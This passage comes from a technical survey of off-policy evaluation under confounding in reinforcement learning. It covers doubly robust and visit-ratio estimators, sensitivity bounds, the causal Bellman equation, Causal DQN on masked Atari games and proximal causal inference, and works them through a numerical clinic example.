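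Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, recommends estimating coverage before trying to improve on the existing policy. If coverage is poor, he advises reporting a range for the policy's value and delaying deployment until more data are available.

### Doubly robust estimation

A fitted Q-function can be biased, and importance weights can be noisy. The doubly robust estimator starts with the fitted values and uses the weights only to correct their errors. It averages the following over trajectories:

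V̂(s₁) + Σ γ^(t−1) · ρₜ · [rₜ + γ · V̂(sₜ₊₁) − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ)]

Here Q̂ is the fitted Q-function and V̂ is its average over the target policy's actions. The bracket is the one-step error of the fit. If Q̂ is correct, the bracket averages to zero, so incorrect weights do not bias the estimate. If the weights are correct, the second term removes the bias of an incorrect Q̂.

Suppose the clinic's analyst estimates the recovery rate of mild patients on the drug as 0.8 instead of 0.9. The fitted value is 0.3 · 0.5 + 0.7 · 0.8 = 0.71. Among the 70 mild patients who took both doses, the model predicts 56 recoveries, but 63 occurred. Each of the 7 extra recoveries has weight 20, so together they add 140/2,000 = 0.07 and raise the estimate to the correct 0.78.

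Suppose instead that Q̂ is right but the analyst wrongly assumes that physicians tossed a coin at the second visit. Importance weighting then gives 0.40, or 0.58 after dividing by the sum of the weights. The doubly robust estimate stays at 0.78. With both mistakes, it is 0.72.

The remaining bias depends on the product of the errors in Q̂ and in the estimate of b. Two moderately accurate fits can therefore give an accurate value estimate and a valid confidence interval if overlap is adequate. Analysts usually fit both on one part of the data and apply them to another to reduce bias from overfitting.

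Double robustness protects against bias much better than against noise. In Rawat's home-visiting simulation, with 16 steps and 500 trajectories, an incorrect outcome model used alone had a typical error of 0.41, almost all of it bias. Adding the correct weights removed nearly all of the bias, but the typical error rose to 0.78. More data would favour the doubly robust estimator, because it would reduce that estimator's noise but not the outcome model's bias.

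### Weighting by visit frequencies

Trajectory weights become extreme because they require a patient's entire past to match the target policy. In an MDP this is unnecessary, because the current state and action already determine what to expect next. It is enough to compare how often the two policies reach each state and action:

w(s, a) = (share of steps at s, a under π) / (share of steps at s, a in the records)

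With discounting, later steps count less toward the shares under π, and the value is the average of w(s, a) · r over the records, divided by 1 − γ.

When the number of steps is fixed, each step has its own ratio. At the clinic's second visit, the target policy would produce 30% severe and 70% mild patients, all on the drug. In the records, severe patients on the drug make up 45% of second visits, and mild patients on the drug make up 5%. Dividing the target shares by the recorded shares gives ratios of 0.30/0.45 ≈ 0.67 for severe patients and 0.70/0.05 = 14 for mild patients. These ratios apply to everyone who took the drug at the second visit, including those who missed the first dose. The records contain 450 recoveries among severe patients on the drug and 90 among mild patients on the drug, so the estimate is (450 · 0.67 + 90 · 14)/2,000 = 0.78. The effective sample size rises from 136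 to 200.

The advantage grows with the horizon. At 64 steps in Rawat's simulation, the variance of the visit ratio is 6.3, while that of the trajectory weights is 5.8 billion.

Visit ratios require the state to be Markov. They pool severe patients who took the first dose with those who missed it, so the estimate is wrong if unrecorded frailty makes the two groups differ. Even then, trajectory weighting and the g-formula stay correct if physicians responded only to recorded severity.

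The analyst also has to estimate the ratio. Every step that the target policy reaches is either a starting point or follows another such step, so the ratio satisfies an equation much like Bellman's. *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness* (2026) applies this equation repeatedly, as fitted Q-evaluation does with Bellman's. Its guarantees require only that the chosen family of functions can approximate the true ratio, which is a weaker condition than completeness.

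Rawat describes an application to HeartSteps, a trial that sent sedentary adults activity suggestions with probability 0.6 at each of five times a day for 42 days. For someone available at all 210 decision times, the chance of receiving a suggestion every time, and so matching a policy of always sending one, was below 1 in 10⁴⁶. Liao and colleagues instead combined visit ratios with fitted values for 37 participants. They estimated that sending suggestions only when people were at home or work would add about 55 steps in the half hour after each decision, compared with never sending any. The confidence interval narrowly included zero.

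### The same methods in two fields

Statisticians and reinforcement learning researchers developed many of these methods separately. G-computation, which evaluates the g-formula with fitted regressions or probabilities, corresponds to planning in a fitted model and to fitted Q-evaluation. In 2000, Robins and colleagues published work on inverse-probability weighting for treatment sequences, and Precup, Sutton and Singh published work on importance sampling for reinforcement learning. Both methods use the same kind of ratio, but the statistical one usually fits a model of how outcomes depend on treatment instead of averaging the reweighted returns of one policy.

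Rawat proves that Murphy's recursion for finding the *best* treatment regime is exactly the Bellman optimality equation of an MDP whose state is the patient's full recorded history, with no discounting and no reward before the final outcome. In the statistical version of Q-learning, the analyst regresses the outcome on the history and the last treatment, predicts each patient's outcome under the best last treatment, and uses that prediction as the outcome in a regression for the previous treatment.

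One application used data from STAR*D, a trial of treatments for depression in which patients who had not recovered could switch treatment or add another. Under the resulting rule, patients would switch at the trial's second level if their depression scores had been falling too slowly, and everyone who reached the third level would switch. The trial randomised specific treatments only within each patient's stated preference for switching or adding, so the choice between the two was observational, and it would have been a mistake to analyse it as random.

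Statisticians explicitly state the assumptions that there is no unmeasured confounding, that overlap holds, and that a patient's recorded outcome is the one they would have had under the recorded treatments, whatever other patients received. Reinforcement learning researchers could usually leave these conditions unstated because their own program or simulator chose the actions. Bareinboim and colleagues observe that the literature still mostly takes for granted that the agent's model matches the environment.

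Reinforcement learning assumes a Markov state, and often transition probabilities that stay the same over time. The statistical methods can avoid both assumptions by conditioning on the whole history. This is safer, but it can make estimates much less precise when there are many steps. *A review of off-policy evaluation in reinforcement learning* (Uehara, Shi and Kallus, 2025) discusses the efficiency bound, which is roughly the smallest variance that a well-behaved estimator can achieve in large samples. The bound can grow exponentially with the number of steps without the Markov assumption, but the growth can be polynomial when the assumption holds.

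### Variables that the deployed policy will not see

A program can learn from records that include severity even if it must later prescribe without knowing it. *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to off-policy evaluation and learning over several decisions. Runtime confounders are recorded variables that influenced the past decisions but will be unavailable when the new policy runs, for example because the law forbids their use.

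The value of the new policy is still identified, because the analyst can see everything relevant that influenced the old decisions. The restriction on the new policy changes only the numerator of the weight for each step:

π(a | what the policy will see) / b(a | everything in the record)

At the one-visit clinic, a program without access to severity could give everyone the drug. Dividing by the probability of treatment given severity yields an estimate of (225/0.9 + 45/0.1)/1,000 = 0.70, which is correct. If an analyst deleted severity from the records to match the program's inputs, every denominator would be 0.5 and the estimate would be 0.54, the confounded figure. Kim and colleagues also give a doubly robust version, in which Q̂ uses the full record even though the policy does not.

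Leaving the variable out of the analysis causes a bias that could have been avoided. If the variable is unavailable at deployment, even the best possible policy can perform worse than one that uses it. At the clinic there is no such loss, because the drug helps both kinds of patients and the best policy therefore doesn't depend on severity.

Kim and colleagues tested their method on simulated data with three withheld variables. When these variables influenced the recorded decisions more strongly, a method that discarded them learned worse policies, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time. In a simulator of Alzheimer's disease, correcting for the withheld variables made little difference to the learned policy. But knowing the disease subtype at deployment raised the policy's value by 6.05 on the simulator's outcome scale, while none of the other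 five withheld variables had a clear effect. A clinic could use such estimates to decide which test is worth paying for.

### Choosing an estimator

Rawat compared seven estimators on the simulated home-visiting programme. All errors are root mean squared, and those in the last column are percentages of the true value.

| Estimator | Error, 16 steps, 2,000 trajectories | Relative error, 64 steps, 500 trajectories |
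|---|---|---|
| Fitted model | 0.11 | 3% |
| Visit ratios | 0.21 | 13% |
| Weighted doubly robust | 0.34 | 21% |
| Doubly robust | 0.37 | 124% |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.46 | 29% |
| Importance weighting, step by step | 0.60 | 206% |
| Importance weighting, whole trajectories | 1.56 | 285% |

The programme is an MDP with only five states, which favours the fitted model and the visit ratios. A fitted model is a good choice for small MDPs like this one. When there are only a few decisions and the behaviour policy is known or well understood, as in a randomised trial, the doubly robust estimator is probably the best default. Over long horizons, visit ratios combined with a fitted Q-function are more promising, if the Markov assumption is credible. Weighting whole trajectories makes sense only for very short plans.

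Choosing among several fitted Q-functions is harder than choosing among ordinary prediction models, which can be compared by their squared errors on held-out data. In *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026) point out that a Q-function's squared one-step error also includes random variation in the next state's predicted value. This can favour a candidate whose values are wrong but vary little between states.

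For each rival, their method multiplies a candidate's held-out one-step errors by its difference from that rival and averages the products. If the rival is close to the truth, that difference is close to the candidate's error, so a bad candidate will tend to produce a large average. The method then subtracts a penalty for large differences and selects the candidate whose largest result against any rival is smallest. On a simulated hopping robot, it was often more accurate than an earlier tournament method, and on a second benchmark the two were comparable.

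Some researchers report several estimators. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) reports results from a fitted model, fitted Q-evaluation, weighted importance sampling and a weighted doubly robust estimator. It also mixes 5% of uniformly random choice into its estimated behaviour policy, which keeps the weights finite but can hide a lack of overlap. Agreement among these estimators is evidence against a bad fit or unstable weights, but not against confounding. If the one-visit clinic had never recorded severity, all four would estimate the recovery rate on the drug as 0.54.

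## Bounding a policy's value when a cause is hidden

If the clinic's records omit severity, they no longer determine how many patients would recover if everyone got the drug, but they still rule out some answers. Partial identification means finding the range of values that fit the data and the assumptions, and reporting that range instead of a single estimate.

### The confounded MDP

In a confounded MDP, the same hidden cause u can affect the action, the reward and the next state: a ← f(s, u), r ← g(s, a, u) and s′ ← h(s, a, u). *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) defines a confounded MDP as one where the environment draws a new u from a distribution P(u) at every step. The learner never sees u, and its policy can use only s.

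If u lasted from one step to the next instead of being drawn afresh, the learner would also face a POMDP. Most of the methods below assume that hidden causes don't last. That is a strong assumption in medicine, because a frail patient is usually still frail a month later.

### Bounds without further assumptions

Half of the clinic's patients took the drug, and 54% of them recovered. These patients would also have recovered if the clinic had given the drug to everyone. Nobody saw the other half on the drug, so their recovery rate on it could be anything from 0 to 1. The overall rate with the drug is therefore between

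0.5 · 0.54 + 0.5 · 0 = 0.27 and 0.5 · 0.54 + 0.5 · 1 = 0.77.

The same reasoning gives an interval of 0.375 to 0.875 without the drug. The true rates, 0.70 and 0.55, are inside these intervals. Adding more patients would not narrow the intervals, because each interval's width is the share of patients who received the other treatment.

The drug's effect could be anything from −0.605 to 0.395. With two actions and outcomes between 0 and 1, this range always has width 1 and includes zero. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, trace such bounds to Manski's 1990 work and note that they are too wide to show that one action is better than another. The bounds can still refute some claims. If a vendor promised a recovery rate of 0.8 from giving everyone the drug, the clinic's records would be enough to disprove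 it.

### Limiting the influence of the hidden cause

To get narrower intervals, the analyst has to assume something about the hidden cause. The marginal sensitivity model limits how far it can shift the odds of treatment. If b(a | s) is the probability of an action given the recorded state, and b(a | s, u) is its probability when u is also known, then the model requires

1/Λ ≤ [b(a | s, u) / (1 − b(a | s, u))] / [b(a | s) / (1 − b(a | s))] ≤ Λ

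With Λ = 1 there is no hidden confounding, and as Λ grows the bounds approach the worst-case ones.

At the clinic, the overall odds of getting the drug are 1. A limit of 2 means that every patient's odds were between ½ and 2, so each patient got the drug with a probability between ⅓ and ⅔. Each treated patient then has an importance weight between 1.5 and 3. For the lowest possible recovery rate, we give the weight 1.5 to everyone who recovered and 3 to everyone who did not, and divide by the sum of the weights:

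0.54 · 1.5 / (0.54 · 1.5 + 0.46 · 3) = 0.37

Swapping the weights gives an upper end of 0.70. Without the drug, the same calculation gives 0.60 to 0.86, which excludes the true rate of 0.55. The arithmetic is right, but the limit should have been 9, because severe patients had odds of 9 and mild patients had odds of 1/9.

This self-normalised calculation is also looser than it needs to be. Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Fitted-Q-Evaluation and Iteration under Sequentially Exogenous Unobserved Confounders*, work with the ratio

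W = b(a | s) / b(a | s, u)

The true effect of an action is the average recorded outcome after weighting each case by its W. A severe patient on the drug has W = 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 and a mild one has W = 0.5/0.1 = 5, which turns the recorded 0.54 into the true 0.70. The analyst can't see W, but knows that it must average 1 among the patients who took the action. Enforcing this condition narrows the intervals:

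| Assumption | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 to 0.77 | 0.375 to 0.875 |
| Limit 2, self-normalised | 0.37 to 0.70 | 0.60 to 0.86 |
| Limit 2, W averages 1 | 0.41 to 0.66 | 0.63 to 0.81 |
| Limit 9, W averages 1 | 0.30 to 0.74 | 0.42 to 0.86 |
| *True rate* | *0.70* | *0.55* |

With the wrong limit, the sharper method now misses both true rates. With the correct limit it covers both, but the intervals are barely narrower than with no assumption at all. (The self-normalised interval for the drug at a limit of 9 would be 0.12 to 0.91, which is even wider than the worst case.)

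An analyst can't learn the right limit from the data. Bruns-Smith and Zhou describe the common approach of comparing the hidden cause with recorded ones. If smoking shifts the odds of treatment by a factor of 1.5, and the analyst doubts that any hidden variable has twice the explanatory power of smoking, a limit of 3 may be reasonable. This approach would fail at the clinic, where nobody recorded the physicians' main reason for prescribing.

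An analyst can also report the limit at which a conclusion stops holding, which Namkoong and colleagues, following the statistician Paul Rosenbaum, call the design sensitivity. At the clinic, the sharper intervals begin to overlap at a limit of about 1.84. The analyst could then tell the physicians that the drug looks harmful unless something unrecorded changed the odds of treatment by a factor of 1.84, and the physicians would know that severity changed them by much more.

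### Confounding at one step or at every step

Longer plans make the intervals wider. Suppose the two-visit clinic had not recorded severity either. Of its 2,000 patients, 340 took the drug at both visits and 198 of them recovered. With no further assumptions, the recovery rate from treating everyone twice is between 198/2,000 ≈ 0.10 and (198 + 1,660)/2,000 ≈ 0.93, depending on how many of the other 1,660 patients would have recovered. If only one in a million recorded trajectories matched a 20-step plan, the interval would cover almost the whole range from 0 to 1.

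Limiting the confounding at each step does not prevent this. Namkoong and colleagues give an example in which actions have no effect. A hidden coin toss U before the first step determines the final outcome, which is 1 or 0. The old decision-maker chooses between two actions at every step and slightly favours action 1 if U = 1. If the odds of choosing action 1 are twice as high when U = 1 as when U = 0, the probabilities are 0.59 and 0.41. For a single step, importance weighting gives action 1 a value of 0.59. For ten steps, it gives a value of 0.97 to always choosing action 1 and 0.03 to never choosing it, although both are worth 0.5. Trajectories with ten identical actions are rare, and nearly all of those with action 1 occur when U = 1.

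Their solution is to assume that the hidden cause influenced only one decision, at a known step. Their example is sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Undiagnosed heart failure might delay a patient's first antibiotics, while later treatment follows protocols based on recorded measurements. The hidden cause can keep affecting the patient's health, as long as it influences the other decisions only through the recorded history.

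The two-visit clinic fits this assumption because its physicians tossed a coin at the first visit. The 1,000 patients who got the first dose are therefore a random sample, and the bounds for treating twice narrow from 0.10–0.93 to 0.20–0.86. The narrower bounds hold however strong the confounding is at the second visit.

Namkoong and colleagues do impose such a limit, Γ, on the ratio between the odds of an action under any two values of the hidden cause. The marginal model compares one value with the average, so the one-visit clinic has Γ = 81 but Λ = 9. A naive lower bound divides every positive weighted return by Γ and multiplies every negative one by Γ. They obtain a tighter bound by fitting a regression for each action at the confounded step, counting overestimates Γ times as much as underestimates.

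They tested both bounds on a sepsis simulator with 1,440 states and eight combinations of treatments. Two of the policies differed only in whether they gave antibiotics at the start, and giving them was better. In data with a true Γ of 5, the tighter bounds showed that antibiotics were better up to Γ = 5.6, and the naive bounds only up to 1.75. The method depends on trajectory weights, and they found that overlap became a problem beyond ten steps.

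### Long and infinite horizons

If confounding can affect every step, the uncertainty in the weights multiplies across steps. With two equally likely actions and Λ = 2, each step's weight could be between 0.75 and 1.5 times the value estimated from the records. After ten steps, the product of the weights could be between 0.06 and 58 times its estimated value.

*Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Kallus and Zhou, 2020) avoids the product by using long-run visit ratios, one for each state. These ratios must satisfy a balance condition, which requires the share of time the new policy spends in a state to match how often it arrives there. Hidden confounding leaves the weights in this condition uncertain, so many sets of ratios may satisfy it.

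A linear program can check whether any weights within the sensitivity limit make a given set of ratios balance. Finding which of the possible ratios give the policy its lowest and highest values is harder, because the problem is not convex. Kallus and Zhou prove that the exact interval is sharp, meaning every value in it fits the data and assumptions. They propose a gradient method for practical use, but it can miss the extremes and so give too narrow an interval. In one test, on a random walk between two states with a true sensitivity limit of 3, the bounds at that limit contained the policy's true value in every version they tried.

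The method requires the visit ratio for a state to be the same for every value of the hidden cause. This holds if the environment draws the cause afresh at each step. It does not hold in general for a fixed trait such as socio-economic status, although Kallus and Zhou say it does. Suppose the state records whether a patient took the drug last month. Patients with some trait took it 90% of the time and others 10%, while the new policy would treat everyone half the time. The ratio for "took the drug" is then 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 for the first group and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for the second.

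Bruns-Smith and Zhou also assume that hidden causes have no memory. They point out that this assumption can be tested, because it implies that the recorded states and actions have the Markov property. The two-visit clinic would violate the assumption if severity were not recorded, because the first dose changes severity at the second visit.

Their method adapts fitted Q-iteration, which resembles fitted Q-evaluation but uses the best next action instead of the target policy's. Instead of the ordinary average of the regression targets, the robust version finds the lowest average that any permitted weights W could produce. For a given state and action this has a simple solution:

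lower bound = α · (average target) + (1 − α) · (average of the worst 1/(1 + Λ) of targets)

where α = b(a | s) + (1 − b(a | s))/Λ. For the clinic's drug and Λ = 2, α is 0.75. The worst third of outcomes are all failures, so the bound is 0.75 · 0.54 + 0.25 · 0 ≈ 0.41, as in the table.

The analyst first estimates the cut-off for the worst targets and then fits the Q-function. An error in the cut-off would carry over into the Q-function, so Bruns-Smith and Zhou add a correction that greatly reduces the effect of that error. In a four-step simulation with Λ = 15, the correction reduced the mean squared error of the estimated bound from 433 to 2.7.

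*Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation* (2022) reports that any method that fits a function of states and actions by regression can produce worst-case bounds on a policy's value over a fixed number of steps. It also reports that fitting a transition model gives sharper lower bounds and makes it easier for experts to suggest limits on how strongly the hidden cause affects outcomes.

Bruns-Smith and Zhou calculate how far the robust value falls below the ordinary one as the horizon grows, for a simple system in which the next state is a multiple θ of the current one plus noise. The gap grows at most linearly with the number of steps if |θ| is below 1, quadratically if it equals 1, and exponentially if it is above 1, in which case the values themselves also grow exponentially. The gap grows only with the logarithm of Λ, so in this example a long horizon can widen it more than strong confounding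 at each step.

They also applied the method to sepsis patients in MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records. Each patient's treatment involved up to 11 decisions, each a choice among 25 combinations of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The reward was +1 for leaving hospital and −1 for death. Ordinary fitted Q-iteration predicted clearly positive outcomes for most patients under the policy it learned. With a limit of only 2, the same policy's average lower bound was slightly negative. A policy trained on the robust values had a positive average lower bound, but at a limit of 3 even the robust values were mostly negative.

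Some of the estimated values were below −1, which is impossible because each patient can die only once, so part of this pessimism must come from estimation error. The bounds are also not tight when there are more than two actions. Even so, the policy's high ordinary value is not evidence that it would save lives.

### The causal Bellman equation

The worst-case calculation for the clinic extends to an MDP with no sensitivity limit. *Causal Eligibility Traces for Confounding Robust Off-Policy Evaluation* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) calls the result the causal Bellman equation.

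In state s, divide the hidden values u into those for which the old decision-maker would choose action a and those for which it would choose something else. The first group has probability b(a | s). For these values the records already show what a does, because the old decision-maker took it. For the second group the records show only the effects of other actions. The reward for a could then be as low as the minimum, r_min, and the next state could be the worst one. Adding the two groups gives a lower bound on the Q-function:

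Q_low(s, a) = b(a | s) · [R̃(s, a) + γ · Σ P̃(s′ | s, a) · V_low(s′)] + (1 − b(a | s)) · [r_min + γ · min V_low]

Here R̃ and P̃ are the average rewards and transition probabilities in the records, and the minimum is over all states. V_low(s) is the average of Q_low over the policy's actions when evaluating a fixed policy, and the maximum of Q_low over all actions when searching for the policy with the best guaranteed value. The upper bound uses the highest reward and the best next state instead.

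The equation remains valid when overlap fails. If the old decision-maker never took a in s, the first term disappears and the bound depends entirely on the worst case. Zhang and Bareinboim show that the bounds are sharp, so tightening them requires further assumptions. Knowing which states can follow s would help, for example, because the worst state in the environment may not be one of them.

In one example, an agent crosses a grid while the wind pushes it around. The policy that generated the data could sense the wind, but the learner can't. Standard off-policy methods gave wrong values for a policy that ignores the wind, while the causal bounds contained the true values. The derivation again assumes that the hidden values are drawn anew at each step, so it would not hold if the wind kept blowing in the same direction.

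### Causal DQN and the masked Atari games

The causal Bellman equation requires estimates of b, R̃ and P̃ and a search over all states, which is impractical if the state is a video game screen. Li and colleagues use the equation to train a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the Q-value of every action from such images. They call it Causal DQN.

For each recorded step (s, a, r, s′), the network learns towards one target for the action the demonstrator took and another for every action it did not take:

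taken: r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

not taken: r_min + γ · min over states of max Q(state, a′)

The first target is the ordinary DQN update, and the second is the pessimistic one. The program does not need to estimate b(a | s), because the network learns the average of its targets. If the demonstrator takes an action in 30% of the visits to a state, 30% of that action's targets are ordinary and 70% are pessimistic, as the equation requires. To approximate the worst state, the program samples some states at random and takes the one with the lowest estimated value. The sample can miss the true minimum, so the trained network does not give a strict lower bound.

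Li and colleagues tested Causal DQN on twelve Atari games. The demonstrator was a strong, trained agent that saw the full screen. The learner saw a screen with some areas masked, which the researchers chose by mapping which parts of the image the demonstrator relied on. In Pong, the mask hid the opponent's paddle and the score. The demonstrator tends to hit the ball to the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner, so centre shots look better in the masked records than they really are.

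They compared it with three ordinary DQNs. One played the masked game itself, and the other two, one of which had a memory, learned from the demonstrator's play. The table shows average scores over five runs, each trained for one million steps:

| Game | Demonstrator | DQN, own play | DQN, demonstrations | DQN with memory, demonstrations | Causal DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 232.4 | 44.0 | 37.8 | 59.0 | 282.6 |
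| Asterix | 3,080.6 | 650.0 | 429.0 | 479.0 | 2,587.0 |
| Boxing | 89.0 | −0.62 | −9.8 | −6.9 | 71.5 |
| Breakout | 219.2 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 4.9 | 131.2 |
| ChopperCommand | 1,280.0 | 1,192.0 | 1,076.0 | 1,116.0 | 1,658.0 |
| Gopher | 5,480.6 | 288.8 | 752.0 | 485.6 | 7,327.2 |
| KungFuMaster | 35,400.0 | 12,416.0 | 13,674.0 | 6,526.0 | 44,196.0 |
| MsPacman | 2,316.8 | 1,191.6 | 881.8 | 787.4 | 1,747.6 |
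| Pong | 20.8 | −20.8 | −20.8 | −20.4 | 21.0 |
| Qbert | 4,420.6 | 322.5 | 208.5 | 253.5 | 4,458.5 |
| RoadRunner | 16,560.6 | 1,154.0 | 1,168.0 | 484.0 | 27,414.0 |
| Seaquest | 1,412.4 | 237.2 | 281.6 | 164.8 | 980.0 |

Causal DQN had the best score of the four learners in every game and beat the demonstrator in seven. In Gopher, where the player protects carrots from a gopher, the demonstrator tracked the animal as it tunnelled. Causal DQN couldn't see the tunnels, so it waited near the centre and moved only when the gopher broke through. This worked better than the demonstrator's strategy. Li and colleagues suggest that the demonstrator may have relied on irrelevant details of the screen.

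The improvement is impressive, but it is less clear how much of it comes from handling confounding. The opponent's position in Pong depends on where the opponent was a moment ago, so the hidden variable persists and the theory behind the method does not strictly apply. At least in Pong, the masks also covered information that a player can do without, which favours a cautious strategy. Training lasted only one million steps, whereas the DQN that played for itself usually began to improve after about three million.

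Part of the result also has a simpler explanation. A DQN that learns only from a skilled demonstrator can fail without any confounding, because nothing corrects its overestimates of actions that the demonstrator rarely takes. Causal DQN lowers those estimates, which is close to imitation when the demonstrator's choice is predictable from the visible screen. None of the three baselines imitates the demonstrator or uses pessimistic estimates for untaken actions. Comparing Causal DQN with methods that do either would help to separate the two explanations, as would running all of the methods on the unmasked games.

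### When pessimism chooses the wrong action

The policy with the highest guaranteed value can still be the worse policy. At the one-visit clinic, the lower bounds on the recovery rate are 0.27 with the drug and 0.375 without it, so a pessimistic learner withholds the drug from everyone. The recovery rate is then 55%, which satisfies the guarantee, but it would have been 70% with the drug.

The physicians already achieve a recovery rate of 0.645, so a clinic that wanted to be safe would keep them in charge rather than adopt a policy guaranteed a rate of at least 0.375. Lower bounds are therefore most useful for approving a new policy when they exceed the value of current practice, and neither does here.

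Knowing the true sensitivity limit would not change the pessimistic choice, because the lower bound without the drug is higher at every limit. Knowing the direction of the confounding is more useful. Suppose the physicians confirm that they gave the drug to sicker patients. Suppose also that, as a result, the untreated patients would have done at least as well on the drug as the treated patients did, and the treated patients would have done no better without it than the untreated patients did. The rate with the drug is then at least 0.5 · 0.54 + 0.5 · 0.54 = 0.54, and the intervals become 0.54 to 0.77 with the drug and 0.375 to 0.75 without it. A pessimistic learner would now give everyone the drug.

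The guarantee of 0.54 is still below the physicians' 0.645, so the records alone do not justify replacing the physicians. If the clinic can run a trial, the upper bounds matter more, because they show which options might still beat current practice. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (Juliani, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) uses upper bounds from the causal Bellman equation in this way to guide simulated robots as they learn by acting.

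## Recovering a policy's value from proxies and instruments

Records that omit severity sometimes contain other useful variables, such as a test result that reflects severity or a travel distance that affects who gets treated. Under suitable assumptions, an analyst can use these variables to determine the drug's effect exactly instead of only bounding it.

### Two proxies at the clinic

A proxy is a recorded variable that carries information about a hidden cause. Suppose the clinic gave every patient a lab test before treatment, and the test was positive for 80% of severe and 20% of mild patients. Adjusting for the test result as if it were severity gives recovery rates of 0.57 with the drug and 0.72 without it, so the drug still looks harmful. This happens because the test misclassifies a fifth of patients, and among patients with the same result, physicians still gave the drug more often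 to the severe ones.

Proximal causal inference uses the test in another way. *Comparing Two Proxy Methods for Causal Identification* (2025) traces the approach to work by Miao and colleagues in 2018. The analyst looks for a bridge function, which assigns a number to each test result so that the numbers average to the right recovery rate for each kind of patient. For the drug, the bridge h must satisfy

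severe patients: 0.8 · h(positive) + 0.2 · h(negative) = 0.5

mild patients: 0.2 · h(positive) + 0.8 · h(negative) = 0.9

The solution is h(positive) = 0.367 and h(negative) = 1.033. Half of all patients test positive, so the average of h over the clinic is 0.5 · 0.367 + 0.5 · 1.033 = 0.70, the true recovery rate if everyone gets the drug. Without the drug, the bridge values are 0.133 and 0.967, which average to 0.55, the true recovery rate if no one gets it.

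*Decision-Aware Proximal Bridge Learning for Optimal Treatment Selection* (2026) explains that the bridge averages to the causal effect but is not itself that effect. Its value of 1.033 is too high to be a recovery rate because the bridge exaggerates the difference between positive and negative results to correct for the test's errors.

These two equations use the recovery rates of severe and mild patients, which the analyst doesn't have. A second proxy gets around this. Suppose the records also show who arrived by ambulance, which 80% of severe and 20% of mild patients did. The 500 patients on the drug then divide as follows:

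| Arrival | Patients | Tested positive | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| By ambulance | 370 | 290 | 189 |
| Otherwise | 130 | 80 | 81 |

The analyst looks for bridge values that reproduce the number of recoveries in each row:

290 · h(positive) + 80 · h(negative) = 189

80 · h(positive) + 50 · h(negative) = 81

The solution is again 0.367 and 1.033, and the calculation doesn't use severity. The method works because the two rows are different mixtures of severe and mild patients, and arrival is otherwise unrelated to the test result and to recovery. A bridge that gives the right total for two different mixtures must also be right for each kind of patient.

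In general, with Z for the action-side proxy (arrival) and W for the outcome-side proxy (the test), the analyst solves the first equation for h and puts the result into the second:

E[Y | a, z] = E[h(W, a) | a, z] for every value z

E[Y | do(a)] = E[h(W, a)]

A treatment bridge assigns a weight to each value of Z, and these weights act as importance weights. For the drug, the weights are −1.85 for ambulance patients and 12.96 for the others, and (189 · (−1.85) + 81 · 12.96)/1,000 is again 0.70. According to *An Introduction to Proximal Causal Learning* (2020), combining the two bridges gives a doubly robust estimator.

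### What the proxies must satisfy

The method needs proxies that reflect all variation in the hidden cause, a condition formally called completeness. *Semiparametric proximal causal inference* (2020) defines it for a given action and given recorded covariates. If a function of the hidden cause averages to zero at every value of the proxy, then that function must be zero everywhere.

For categorical variables, the proxy needs at least as many categories as the hidden cause. If severity had three levels, a proxy that recorded only whether the patient arrived by ambulance would have too few. The analyst could still solve the two equations and get an answer, and nothing in the calculation would show that it was wrong. *Partial Identification of Causal Effects Using Proxy Variables* (2023) warns that without completeness, an analyst may be able to obtain only bounds.

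For the proxies to be valid, arrival may influence the prescription but must not otherwise affect recovery or the test result, and the drug must not affect the test result. Suppose paramedics start treatment on the way, which raises the recovery rate of ambulance patients by five percentage points. The true recovery rate with the drug would then be 0.725, but the proximal estimate would be 0.67. *Fortified Proximal Causal Inference with Many Invalid Proxies* (2025) notes that treating invalid proxies as valid usually biases the estimate.

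*Doubly Robust Proxy Causal Learning with Neural Mean Embeddings* (2026) describes these restrictions as most credible when the order of events, the study design or scientific knowledge supports them. *Semiparametric proximal causal inference* cites a vaccination study that used earlier immunisation visits as action-side proxies and diagnoses such as injuries and eye or ear disorders as outcome-side proxies. A vaccine should not prevent injuries, so if vaccinated people have fewer injuries than unvaccinated people, the two groups probably differ in some other way.

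Even valid proxies can be too weak to be useful. Suppose that 55% of severe and 45% of mild patients tested positive, and that the same percentages arrived by ambulance. The bridge values for the drug become −1.3 and 2.7, which still average 0.70. But among patients on the drug, the share of positive tests is now 54.2% for those who came by ambulance and 53.8% for the rest, and the calculation in effect divides by this small difference. One more recovery in the ambulance group would move the estimate from 0.70 to 0.66, compared with a change of only 0.002 with the original proxies. The number of recoveries in a group of this size typically varies by about eight by chance, so the estimate would be useless with 1,000 patients.

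### Past and future observations as proxies

In a sequence of decisions, the records may already contain both proxies. If the clinic tests its patients every month, last month's result can replace ambulance arrival, and this month's can be the outcome-side proxy.

Tennenholtz, Mannor and Shalit (2019), in *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observable Environments*, turned this idea into what they believe is the first off-policy evaluation result for POMDPs. In their setting, the old decision-maker acted on the hidden state, while the new policy can use only the observed history. They calculate the probability of a particular reward rₜ at step t under the new policy by summing the following over all observable histories:

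Π π(aᵢ | history) · P(rₜ, zₜ | aₜ, Zₜ₋₁) · Wₜ · Wₜ₋₁ · … · W₀

Wᵢ = P(Zᵢ | aᵢ, Zᵢ₋₁)⁻¹ · P(Zᵢ, zᵢ₋₁ | aᵢ₋₁, Zᵢ₋₂) for i ≥ 1

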